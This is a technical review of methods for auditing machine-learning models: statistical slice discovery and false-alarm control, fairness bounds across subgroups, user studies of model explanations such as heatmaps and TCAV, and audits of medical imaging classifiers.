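*L* is the number of real properties and *K* is the number of decoys. *R*(τ) and *D*(τ) are the numbers of real properties and decoys with a gap of at least τ in either direction. Suppose six of ten real properties and 12 of 200 decoys have gaps of at least 25 points. If 6% of decoys reach this threshold by chance, then about 6% of the ten real properties, or 0.6, should too. Dividing 0.6 by the six that did gives an estimate that 10% of them reached it by chance. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which this estimate is 10% or less.

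If a property reaches the threshold, JANUS tests it on the held-out set. It confirms the property only if the same side still has more errors, the gap is at least ten points, and both sides contain enough examples.

Repantis and colleagues first tried this on 160 questions with a weakness they had built in. Each question asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, to find a renewal code in a document of linked tables. In half of the questions, one table listed the code next to the project. In the other half, the model had to look up the project's vendor, then the vendor's subsidiary, then the subsidiary's code. Its error rate was 65% on the questions that needed three lookups and 7.5% on those that needed one. One of its wrong answers was the vendor's identifier, as if it had stopped after the first lookup.

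JANUS confirmed six of the ten properties. Five involved long chains, alone or combined with something else, so they are closer to one finding than five. The sixth was that the model made fewer errors when the rows it needed were near the ends of the tables (22.5% against 50%). The gap for long chains fell from 67 points in the discovery set to 48 in the held-out set. When the researchers divided the same answers in 200 ways, long chains passed every time, while the least stable of the six properties passed 132 times.

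They then tested the same model on two public benchmarks, where nobody knew which patterns were real. They used 150 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and 115 from LongBench v2, which test understanding of long documents. JANUS confirmed no patterns on either benchmark. SliceLine returned groups with error rates of 55–57% on MuSiQue, where the model's overall error rate was 44%, and 85–93% on LongBench v2, where it was 51%.

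SliceLine's groups could still be real, because it searched combinations that JANUS had not tested, such as the three conditions that defined its 93% group. But another analysis of the LongBench answers shows that a large gap can shrink on new examples. In the discovery set, 20 of 34 properties had gaps of at least ten points, but only one of those 20 had a p-value below 0.05. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on inputs with a high density of entity phrases (*p* = 0.008). After a Benjamini–Hochberg adjustment for 34 tests, the p-value was 0.28, and on the held-out examples the gap was only five points.

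### False alarms and missed failures

Decoys are not clearly better than the standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. With the same held-out check and *q* = 0.10, that procedure confirmed the same six properties in the table-lookup test and also found nothing on the two benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues then measured false alarms by shuffling the errors among the examples 50,000 times for each dataset, so that any pattern the methods reported had to be false. The table gives each method's probability of reporting at least one false pattern.

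| Dataset | Benjamini–Hochberg, discovery only | Benjamini–Hochberg, after held-out check | JANUS, discovery only | JANUS, after held-out check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 5.4% | 1.4% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 1.6% | 9.9% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 1.4% | 23.0% | 8.5% |

The held-out check reduced false alarms by more than half for both methods, but JANUS had more than the other method in every case. One reason is the limited number of decoys. If none of 100 decoys reaches a threshold, the formula gives an estimate of zero false findings, even though chance could sometimes produce a gap that large. In a separate run on LongBench v2, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 reduced the final false-alarm rate from 8.4% to 3.7%.

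Missed failures were a bigger problem. The researchers simulated audits of the same sizes in which one property, present in half of the examples, raised the error rate above a 40% baseline by varying amounts. When the true gap was 15 points, JANUS confirmed it in fewer than 10% of the simulations. It confirmed the gap in 80% of simulations only when the gap was about 36–37 points for the table-lookup and MuSiQue settings, and 46–47 points for LongBench v2. JANUS could therefore have missed quite serious failures on the two benchmarks where it found none.

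More data would help, and an approximate formula shows how much. To have an 80% chance of passing the held-out check alone, an audit needs about

*n* ≈ 0.71 / (δ − *c*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / π + *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / (1 − π)]

held-out examples. Here δ is the true gap, *c* is the smallest gap the audit will report, *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the true error rates inside and outside the slice, and π is the slice's share of the data. Take a true gap of 15 points, from 40% to 55%, and a minimum of ten points. If the slice makes up half of the data, the audit needs about 280 held-out examples, compared with the 60 to 80 that Repantis and colleagues had. If it makes up a tenth, the audit needs about 780. A true gap below ten points will usually fail the check however much data the auditor collects, so the choice of minimum determines which failures the audit can report.

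### Bounds that hold for every group at once

A developer may also want to claim that no group's results are much worse than average. This requires a margin of error that remains valid after the developer has checked every group and picked the worst.

Cherian and Candès obtain such margins with the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by repeatedly resampling the existing data. They need only the model's predictions on held-out examples. An auditor with 5,000 such examples draws 5,000 from them at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates every group's error gap. The auditor measures how far each gap has moved from its original value, adjusts for group size, and records the largest deviation. After repeating this several hundred times, the auditor sets every group's margin using a value that 95% of the recorded deviations do not exceed.

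Because the calculation uses the largest deviation across all the groups, the bounds hold for all of them at once with 95% probability. The method also works for some infinite collections of groups, such as all possible age ranges. The guarantee is exact only in large samples. In one simulation, bounds meant to hold 90% of the time did so 84% of the time with 100 examples and about 90% with 1,600.

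With the settings Cherian and Candès recommend, halving a group's size widens its margin by a factor of about 1.4 while the group stays above 1% of the data. Below 1%, halving the size widens the margin by a factor of four. Without this adjustment for size, the bounds were useless for all but the largest groups.

Cherian and Candès distinguish certifying a group, which means showing that the model performs adequately on it, from flagging a group as having a problem. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they ensure a high probability that no certificate is wrong. For flags, they use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which allows a small share to be wrong.

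Cherian and Candès applied both to COMPAS, a program that scores US defendants' risk of reoffending, using data on 6,781 people. They flagged groups whose false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders given a high-risk score, was more than five percentage points above average. The method flagged nearly every group under 25, and among African-American defendants it traced the problem mainly to younger people. The company behind COMPAS preferred a different measure, the share of people with high-risk scores who did reoffend. Cherian and Candès found with 90% confidence that this share was at least 1.87 percentage points higher for African-American defendants than for white defendants. Statistics can't determine which of the two measures a court should care about.

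*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proposes empirical likelihood as an alternative to resampling, which is slow. The method tests a proposed error gap by measuring how far the examples' weights must move from equal to produce exactly that gap. A gap of zero is plausible if it requires only slightly unequal weights, but if it requires very unequal ones, the data are evidence against it. The cut-off comes from a known probability distribution, so the method needs no resampling.

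In their simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 examples, regions meant to contain the true gaps 95% of the time did so 94–95% of the time, compared with 89–93% for Cherian and Candès's unadjusted bootstrap. For ten groups and 4,000 examples, the full set of simulations took about 50 minutes with the bootstrap and two seconds with a simplified version. But with many groups and fewer examples, the simplified version's coverage of the true gaps fell to about 91%. The theory covers only a finite list of groups, and the proof that the method limits false flags requires groups that do not overlap.

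Tang and colleagues also give a weaker certificate. A model passes if the data don't show a gap, so a small sample makes it easier to pass. Cherian and Candès certify a group only if the data show that its gap is within the allowed limit.

To separate small gaps from unacceptable ones, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, test whether a gap exceeds a tolerance fixed in advance, such as ten points. They offer a strict test for formal accusations and more sensitive tests for early warnings. When the true gap is exactly at the tolerance, the strict test raises a false alarm 5% of the time in large samples. With the settings in their simulations, the most sensitive test does so about 13% of the time, but it misses fewer real violations.

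### Combinations of attributes

An auditor must also decide which groups to check. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show why checking one attribute at a time is not enough. Their example is a classifier that accepts only black men and white women, in a population divided equally by race and sex:

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
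| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An audit by race alone or by sex alone finds no difference. If the correct answers are also split equally and at random, the false positive rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but 100% for black men and for white women.

*Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) describes a similar pattern in *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued over a seniority system that disadvantaged Black women hired after 1970. The court refused to let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, partly because the judge worried that protected classes would multiply.

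With *d* yes-or-no attributes there are 2^*d* groups, but the number of examples needed to check them all grows only in proportion to *d*. This is because the probability of a badly wrong estimate falls exponentially as the sample grows, which offsets the exponential growth in the number of groups. For example, an auditor might estimate the share of all applicants who belong to a given group and are accepted. A standard inequality shows that about 2,100 examples are enough to estimate this within five percentage points for 1,024 groups at once, with 95% confidence. For a million groups, about 3,500 examples are enough.

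Finding the worst group is much harder. Kearns and colleagues proved that this is essentially equivalent to a known hard problem, finding a simple rule that predicts labels better than guessing. Here the labels are the classifier's decisions. If the rule "woman and over 60" helps predict who gets rejected, then the classifier treats either the people who fit the rule or those who don't differently from the population as a whole. A fast method that always found such groups would therefore solve the prediction problem, which computer scientists believe no fast method can do in general. This holds even for groups defined by simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes.

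The result concerns the worst case, and real data may be easier. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary linear regression to search for unfairly treated groups in a US community crime dataset with 18 protected attributes, and it worked well enough to help them train fairer classifiers. But a shortcut like this isn't guaranteed to find such groups, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

Hsu and colleagues looked for cases where a fast guarantee is possible. They studied groups made up of everyone whose weighted sum of features, such as age and income, exceeds some threshold. A reasonably efficient audit exists if the features follow a standard bell-shaped distribution and the threshold is zero, so that every group contains half of the population. If the threshold can vary, then under a common assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a useful audit, even when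 the features follow that distribution.

### Groups too small to judge

The favourable sample sizes above are less useful for small groups. An error of five percentage points of the whole population is modest for a group that makes up half of it, but makes an estimate meaningless for a group that makes up 1%. Kearns and colleagues therefore multiply each group's gap by its share of the population and require the result to stay below a limit. They argue that estimation would be impossible without some allowance for size.

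Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, object that weighting a gap by the group's share of the data lowers the standard for small groups, which often include the people an audit is meant to protect. If the limit is 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about every member. The rule can also discourage data collection. A 50-point gap for a group with a 1% share scores 0.005 and passes, but if the auditor collects more data on that group and its share rises to 4%, the same gap scores 0.02 and fails.

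Small groups are common once an audit combines several attributes. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, before considering age. A dataset of 10,000 people would average fewer than four people per group.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be to test whether a system rejects its members unusually often. If the system rejects half of all applicants, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections to show a significant difference. If it rejects 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, even if all of them are rejected. At that rate, a group of 20 would all be rejected by chance about 12% of the time. For small groups, the paper uses a Bayesian method that simulates many rejection rates compatible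 with the data and reports a range for the difference. This avoids approximations that fail in small samples, but the range may still be too wide to show whether the group is rejected unusually often.

An auditor must then decide what to do with an inconclusive result. Himmelreich and colleagues compare two rules. An optimist accepts a model unless the data show that it falls short for some group, while a pessimist rejects it unless the data show that it is good enough for every group. If the required accuracy is 75% and a group has 25 members, then with the margin of error they use, the optimist accepts a model that is right about only 15 members (60%), while the pessimist rejects one that is right about 21 (84%). The two rules differ less as the group grows, so the pessimist's rule gives developers a reason to collect more data on small groups.

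### Inputs missing from the data

Conclusions from all of these methods apply only to the population the examples came from. A test set with no pictures of swimming pools gives no estimate of a bird classifier's error rate on them, and no correction or bound can supply one. JANUS is further limited to confirming properties that somebody has proposed.

Inputs that are rare in testing may be common in use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data include very little snow. An owner in a snowy region may drive through snow on nearly every trip. If a kind of input makes up a share ε of the test distribution, a tester who samples at random needs about 3/ε examples for a 95% chance of seeing it once, or about 30,000 examples for an input that appears once in 10,000 cases. A tester who suspects that snow is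 a problem can collect snowy drives directly, so the calculation matters most for conditions that nobody has thought of. Srivastava also proves, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no feasible number of queries would detect some deliberately planted failures.

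## Experiments with people: subset displays and explanations of internals

A statistical test can only check a failure that somebody has put into words. A person usually has to work out what the twenty photographs returned by a search have in common, and has to judge whether a display of a network's internals points to a fault. Controlled experiments have measured how often people do these tasks correctly.

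### From photographs to hypotheses

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested whether slices help people form correct hypotheses about where a model fails. A hypothesis described a group of images, and it was correct if the model really did badly on that group. They trained an image model to report which objects appear in photographs from COCO, and planted no failures in it. They chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Every photograph in a slice contained the object, so every error was a failure to detect it. The model's miss rate ranged from 17% for giraffes to 42% for broccoli.

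The slices came from three methods. Domino groups images using embeddings from outside the model, PlaneSpot uses the model's own activations, and a baseline drew at random from the photographs the model missed. Each method supplied four slices per object, or 60 in all.

Fifteen computer science students with some experience of machine learning each saw twelve slices, four from each method, without knowing which method had produced them. Each slice appeared as 20 photographs, with red borders around the misses. For each slice, the student wrote one hypothesis, a description that fitted as many of the photographs as possible, ticked the photographs it fitted and rated how hard the task was. Three students described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

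To check a hypothesis such as "people feeding a giraffe", the researchers used CLIP, the image-and-text model, to rank the giraffe photographs by similarity to the description. They looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that matched. A hypothesis counted as correct if the accuracy of the model being tested was at least 20 percentage points lower on these than on 100 typical photographs of the same object. The researchers found enough matching photographs (at least 15) for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

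They also repeated the check twice, once comparing the matches with all photographs of the object and once also changing how CLIP searched for matches.

| Photographs shown | Correct, main check | Correct, compared with all photographs | Correct, different search as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random misses | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

In the main check, only Domino's advantage over random misses was statistically significant (*p* = 0.0007). PlaneSpot's advantage (*p* = 0.38) and the difference between Domino and PlaneSpot (*p* = 0.06) were not. The methods ranked in the same order in all three checks, but the percentages varied a lot, so 73% is not a general success rate for Domino. One reason for the variation is that CLIP ranks clear, typical views higher. The model detected broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked highest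 for "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the matching photographs came from the same collection as the slices and could include the misses that had suggested the hypothesis. The significance tests also treated every hypothesis as an independent observation, although three came from each slice and twelve from each student.

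### Why a coherent slice can suggest a false hypothesis

The students found slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random misses, and on average their descriptions fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs. Johnson and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many photographs a description fitted and whether it was correct (a correlation of 0.06). Descriptions that fitted at least 15 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot descriptions.

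This happens because the search selects photographs partly for being errors. Let *e* be the true error rate in a group, and suppose the search is *w* times as likely to pick a missed photograph from that group as a detected one. The error rate that the person sees is then about

*w* × *e* / (*w* × *e* + 1 − *e*).

Suppose the model misses 17% of giraffes standing with zebras, the same as for giraffes in general. If the search is ten times as likely to pick a miss as a correct prediction, the slice will have an error rate of about 67%. A student would see 20 photographs of giraffes with zebras, 13 of them with red borders, and would reasonably write "giraffes with zebras". That description would be wrong, even though it fits every photograph, because the search left out most of the giraffes with zebras that the model handled correctly. A developer who acted on it would spend money collecting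 unnecessary pictures.

GH-ESD, the hypothesis-first method by Zhang and colleagues, reduces the risk of such false hypotheses by scoring both errors and correctly detected objects against each proposed condition.

Students also often described the same slice differently. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the 40 slices from Domino and PlaneSpot, such as "broccoli on pizza", and all three gave different ones for 30%. A team could make use of the disagreement by testing each description, but a developer working alone would have only one and might not realise there were others. Several students asked to see more than the 20 photographs on the screen, and one wanted to retrieve others to check the hypothesis.

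*Divisi* (2025) presents a tool that allows this for data in tables. A slice in Divisi is a rule, such as "married, with some college education", and the tool shows the error rate across all rows in its evaluation data that fit the rule. Because the rule defines the whole group, users don't have to search for matching examples. Thirteen data scientists used the tool for about an hour each, partly to find errors in a classifier that predicted whether airline passengers were satisfied. Six wrote their own rules to test hunches. Five wondered whether a pattern might be due to chance or a spurious correlation, which the tool could not determine. The study describes how analysts work with Divisi, but it had no comparison tool and did not score the findings, so it does not show how often the analysts were right.

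Preferences are even weaker evidence. In *HiBug2* (2025), all four practitioners preferred the new search tool to its predecessor on every criterion, including the coherence of its slices. Since coherence did not predict correctness in the earlier experiment, their preference is little evidence that the tool would lead them to true failures.

### Three ways to explain a model's internals

In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Later studies found that people often struggled to spot such spurious signals using explanations. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues examined whether explanations had worked in some cases because people already knew what to look for. They tested three kinds of explanation, all of which use the network's internals.

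Feature attribution produces a heatmap that scores each pixel by its influence on the answer. The simplest version is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. A method called SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many copies of the image with random noise added. Integrated gradients starts from a black image, brightens it step by step until it becomes the real one, and adds up the gradients along the way:

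score of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*b* + α(*x* − *b*)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα

Here *x* is the image, *b* is the black image, *S* is the class score and α runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the full image). Guided backpropagation, another variant, discards negative values as it traces the score back through the network.

TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user chooses. To test for a hospital's tag on X-rays, the user would take these steps:

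1. Collect images that contain the tag and others that do not.
2. Record the network's activations for both sets at one layer, and train a simple linear classifier to separate them. Its weights give a direction in the space of activations that leads from "no tag" to "tag".
3. For images of the class in question, multiply the gradient of the class score with respect to the activations by that direction. A positive result means that activations slightly more like those of tagged images would raise the score.

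Adebayo and colleagues trained the linear classifier 100 times for each concept, because a single run can find a direction by chance. TCAV gives no information about concepts the user has not thought to collect examples of.

Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most influenced the model's result on a test image. The influence of a training example on a test example is

−∇ℓ(test)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(training),

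where ℓ is the loss, the gradients are with respect to the model's weights, and *H* is a matrix that describes how the training loss curves as the weights change. The result estimates how the test loss would change if training had given that example slightly more weight, which saves retraining the model. If the most influential examples for a tagged X-ray all carry tags, the model may be relying on the tag. The calculation is expensive for large networks, so Adebayo and colleagues applied it to a simpler linear model that they had trained to imitate the original.

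### Models trained to rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

Adebayo and colleagues built the fault into the training data so that they would know the right answer in advance. They used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In one version of the hand data, they pasted the tag "MGH" onto the X-rays of children in the pre-puberty class. In other versions, they added vertical stripes or blurred the background. Each of these changes predicts the label perfectly in the altered data, though none is related to a child's age.

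They then checked that a model had learned the shortcut. For a signal aligned with class *j*, they defined its spurious score as

P( *f*(*x* with the signal) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ),

where *f*(*x*) is the model's answer for an image *x* without the signal. Suppose a model assigns 400 untagged X-rays to other age groups, and calls 360 of them pre-puberty after somebody pastes on the tag. Its score is 0.90. The researchers counted a model as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

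This check is a counterfactual edit that uses only inputs and outputs, so the researchers judged the white-box explanations against correct answers from a black-box test. Anyone who already suspects that the tag matters can run the same test.

For heatmaps, the researchers used a standard measure of visual similarity. Scores of 0.2–0.4 indicate weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high, while two random images score close to zero. They made these comparisons:

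- **Known-signal detection:** the faulty model's heatmap for a tagged image against an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high score is good.
- **Cause for concern:** the faulty model's heatmap for an untagged image against a sound model's heatmap for the same image. A high score is bad, because the faulty model looks normal.
- **False alarm:** the sound model's heatmap for a tagged image against the faulty model's. A high score is bad, because the sound model looks faulty.

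These are the average scores for the hand X-rays:

| Heatmap method | Detection, tag | Detection, blur | Cause for concern, tag | False alarm, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The heatmaps highlighted a visible tag fairly well but barely showed the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, so a highlighted tag is not good evidence that the model uses it. Guided backpropagation was the best at detecting the tag and the most prone to false alarms.

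The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. Three of the methods scored below 0.4, so the faulty model's heatmaps for untagged images looked different from the sound model's. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown signal. A heatmap of an untagged image cannot highlight the tag, and in practice a developer rarely has a sound copy of the model for comparison.

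TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. When the researchers tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the results for faulty and sound models did not differ significantly, so a radiologist who checked only that the model was using the right bones would have had no warning about the tag.

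Training-point ranking brought up tagged training images only if the test image also had a tag. One common measure of quality, the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's class, could improve when a model was faulty, which would falsely reassure a developer.

Adebayo and colleagues also tried to generate the list of concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. The program isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

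### Would people reject the faulty model?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to assess a dog-breed classifier. Each person rated whether they would recommend it for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers told one of two randomly assigned groups about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, training-point rankings or only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

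| Explanation shown | Sound model, not told | Faulty model, not told | Sound model, told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-point ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who did not know about the signals, every kind of explanation lowered the faulty model's median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant difference. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so these people doubted the model but did not reject it. Those who saw training-point rankings doubted the sound model just as much, so their ratings did not distinguish it from the faulty one.

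Among participants who had been told about possible signals, only TCAV users rejected the faulty model, with a median rating of 2. Being told was not enough by itself, since those who saw only predictions still gave the faulty model a 4. People who saw TCAV scores or SmoothGrad heatmaps rated the faulty model one point below the sound one whether or not they had been told. The information may have led TCAV users who already doubted the faulty model to reject it, more than it helped them tell the models apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this.

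### Different tasks, different scores

Domino's 73% and these lukewarm ratings don't show that slices work better than explanations, because the experiments gave people different tasks. Johnson and colleagues gave students a set of photographs in which most or all of the marked cases were known failures, and asked what the failures had in common. Adebayo and colleagues asked people whether to trust a whole model, and the fault did not have to appear as an error on the images they saw. Someone could describe a fault correctly and still be unsure whether to deploy the model, or could rightly reject a model without being able to describe its fault.

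The failures also differed, since the COCO model's errors arose naturally, while the faulty models relied on signals that researchers had planted. The baseline was random misses for the students' results and predictions without explanations for the ratings. A fair ranking would need an experiment in which two groups of people examined the same faulty models, one with slices and the other with explanations, and answered the same question.

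The experiment with slices also did not cleanly separate black-box from white-box methods, because PlaneSpot uses the model's activations. PlaneSpot scored lower than Domino, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main check, so the case against using internals is weak even within that study.

### Newer studies of what people learn from internals

The heatmaps of 2022 may have been inaccurate, and better ones might help. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much accuracy matters by simulating the data and the classifier, so that they knew which part of each input determined the answer. Two hundred people looked at line graphs with a highlighted stretch and predicted whether the classifier would answer A or B. They had 20 practice rounds with feedback and then 20 rounds without. The classifier's decision depended on a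 local peak or trough, and the highlighting overlapped the correct region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%.

With perfect highlighting, people correctly predicted 69% of the answers, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy was about 63% at 85% overlap, 54% at 70% and 53% at 55%. It was clearly lower at 70% overlap than with perfect highlighting, but it was unclear from the data whether it was also lower at 85%.

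Even perfect highlighting left many people near chance. Only 14 of the 51 people who saw it could name the peaks or troughs, while 31 named something else. Of the 23 who predicted at least 80% of the answers, 12 could state the rule. A heatmap shows which part of an input is important, but the viewer still has to work out what matters about that part. The graphs were deliberately abstract, and a radiologist looking at a highlighted tag would have more context. Still, the result makes it unlikely that more accurate heatmaps alone would solve the problem that Adebayo and colleagues found.

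People were poor judges of their own understanding. In the group with the least accurate highlighting, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group's predictions were close to guesses. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which reports behavioural data from 1,150 participants, found that uninformative explanations made people worse at predicting a classifier's answers.

A display of a language model's internals had a similar effect on confidence. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (*Neural Transparency*, 2025) asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that would offer emotional support. About half of them saw a chart of traits such as empathy and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), which the researchers calculated from the activations that the instructions produced. These participants rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness, but they revised their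 instructions no more often than those without it, and their chatbots had similar traits. They were also no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour.

They did report more trust in the chatbot (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but this result is fragile. Its *p*-value was 0.042 among about ten comparisons, and the change in trust over the session did not differ between the groups. Karny and colleagues did not test whether people who had seen the chart predicted the chatbot's actual replies more accurately. The study therefore gives no evidence that the display improved diagnosis, but does not rule it out.

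### Could slices supply the suspect?

The 2022 results only partly support the argument that explanations are meant for checking a suspected problem, not for finding one. When people knew about the signals, TCAV helped them reject the faulty model but heatmaps and training-point rankings did not, and no method worked well for blur. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that activation-based tools did not help an AI predict whether editing a named feature would change a language model's behaviour.

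Some newer tools show users possible spurious signals. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants look through the concepts that an image classifier relies on and mark those that seem irrelevant. The instructions describe the wolves-and-snow problem, and for one type of model the researchers added some potentially spurious concepts to the list. Recognising a suspicious item on a list is easier than thinking of it unaided, so success at this task would not show that people can discover an unknown signal.

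Slices could in principle reveal a spurious signal that nobody suspected, but only if the signal causes errors in the available data. Suppose a hospital tests the hand X-ray model on 1,000 images, and the 200 from pre-puberty children all carry the tag and the rest do not. The model could classify nearly every image correctly by relying on the tag, so a search for failing slices would find nothing. If the data also included 50 tagged X-rays of older patients, a model with a spurious score of 0.90 would classify about 45 of them as pre-puberty. A search could easily group these errors, and a person looking at them might well notice the tag.

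The person might also blame something else that the images share. In the COCO experiment, 27% of the hypotheses from Domino slices and 51% of those from PlaneSpot slices failed the main check. Using a heatmap to check a wrongly suspected feature would be risky, because heatmaps often highlighted the tag even for models that ignored it. Based on the 2022 evidence, TCAV would be safer, as long as the suspected feature is visible and somebody can collect examples of it. Neither of the two main experiments combined slices with explanations.

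Other researchers have started to combine the approaches in a single tool. CB-SLICE, by Konforti and colleagues, groups errors by the concepts a network got wrong. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAEfarer, a tool that uses a second network to break a text classifier's activations into separate features. It lists each feature with its error rate, how often it is active and the text that activates it most. Users can sort the list by error rate and read examples, much as they would with slices. The researchers gave participants 30 minutes to explore a classifier of news articles and look for features linked to its mistakes. This open-ended task helps to show how people use the tool, but not how often their explanations are correct.

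Once somebody has named a visible signal such as a tag, the easiest check is often to add it to images that lack it and count how many answers change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to build their experiment. This is harder when the suspected signal is difficult to edit, such as the texture of bone. TCAV needs only examples with and without the signal, so it may be more useful there, although the user study did not test such a case.

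## Audits of real systems in medicine and face recognition

In most of the experiments above, researchers planted a fault and then checked whether a tool or a person could find it. Auditors of a model that a hospital might use, or that a company already sells, have no known faults to check their findings against. But the failures they find could harm patients or lead the police to the wrong suspect.

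### Subtypes within a diagnosis

A label such as "lung cancer" covers tumours that look different and grow in different parts of the lung. Hidden stratification occurs when a class contains unlabelled subtypes on which a model performs very differently. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tried three ways to find such subtypes in X-rays, each of which can miss some:

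- Experts choose the subtypes in advance and label every test image. This cannot reveal a subtype the experts leave out, and labelling them all may take too long to be practical.
- A specialist looks through the model's errors for a pattern. The specialist has to recognise the pattern, and a rare but dangerous subtype may cause too few errors to notice.
- A program clusters the images and compares the clusters' error rates. It can separate only subtypes that differ in the numbers it works with.

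Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, used advance labelling on hip X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. An existing model caught 98.1% of the 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Cervical fractures made up 13% of the total but about seven of the roughly twelve that the model missed. The figure for subtle fractures is based on about four misses, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 25%. Still, subtle fractures are probably the ones doctors would most want help with.

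A larger gap in performance can matter less to patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a model on MURA, a public dataset of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal". They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen abnormal image a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect model. The AUC was 0.91 overall and 0.98 for images showing metal hardware, but only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels had marked only 60% of the degenerative cases as abnormal, so the model had learned from many wrong examples. Rarity cannot explain the low score, because degenerative disease was the most common of the subtypes the researchers labelled. They consider this gap unlikely to harm patients, since degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected.

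### Collapsed lungs with and without a drain

A radiologist found the most serious failure by reviewing the errors of a publicly available copy of a well-known chest X-ray classifier. The model's dataset contained 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. Many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. Oakden-Rayner then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set according to whether a drain was visible.

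The model's AUC for detecting collapsed lungs was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. When it reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time for patients with a drain and 60% for those without. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains, so the overall score mostly reflected performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. A hospital that chose this model for its overall score would get much worse performance on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis because an untreated collapsed lung can be life-threatening.

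These figures are better evidence of the failure than of its cause. The model may use the drain as a shortcut, but untreated collapsed lungs might also be harder to see for other reasons. Counterfactual edits that erase the drain from the images would help to separate the two explanations.

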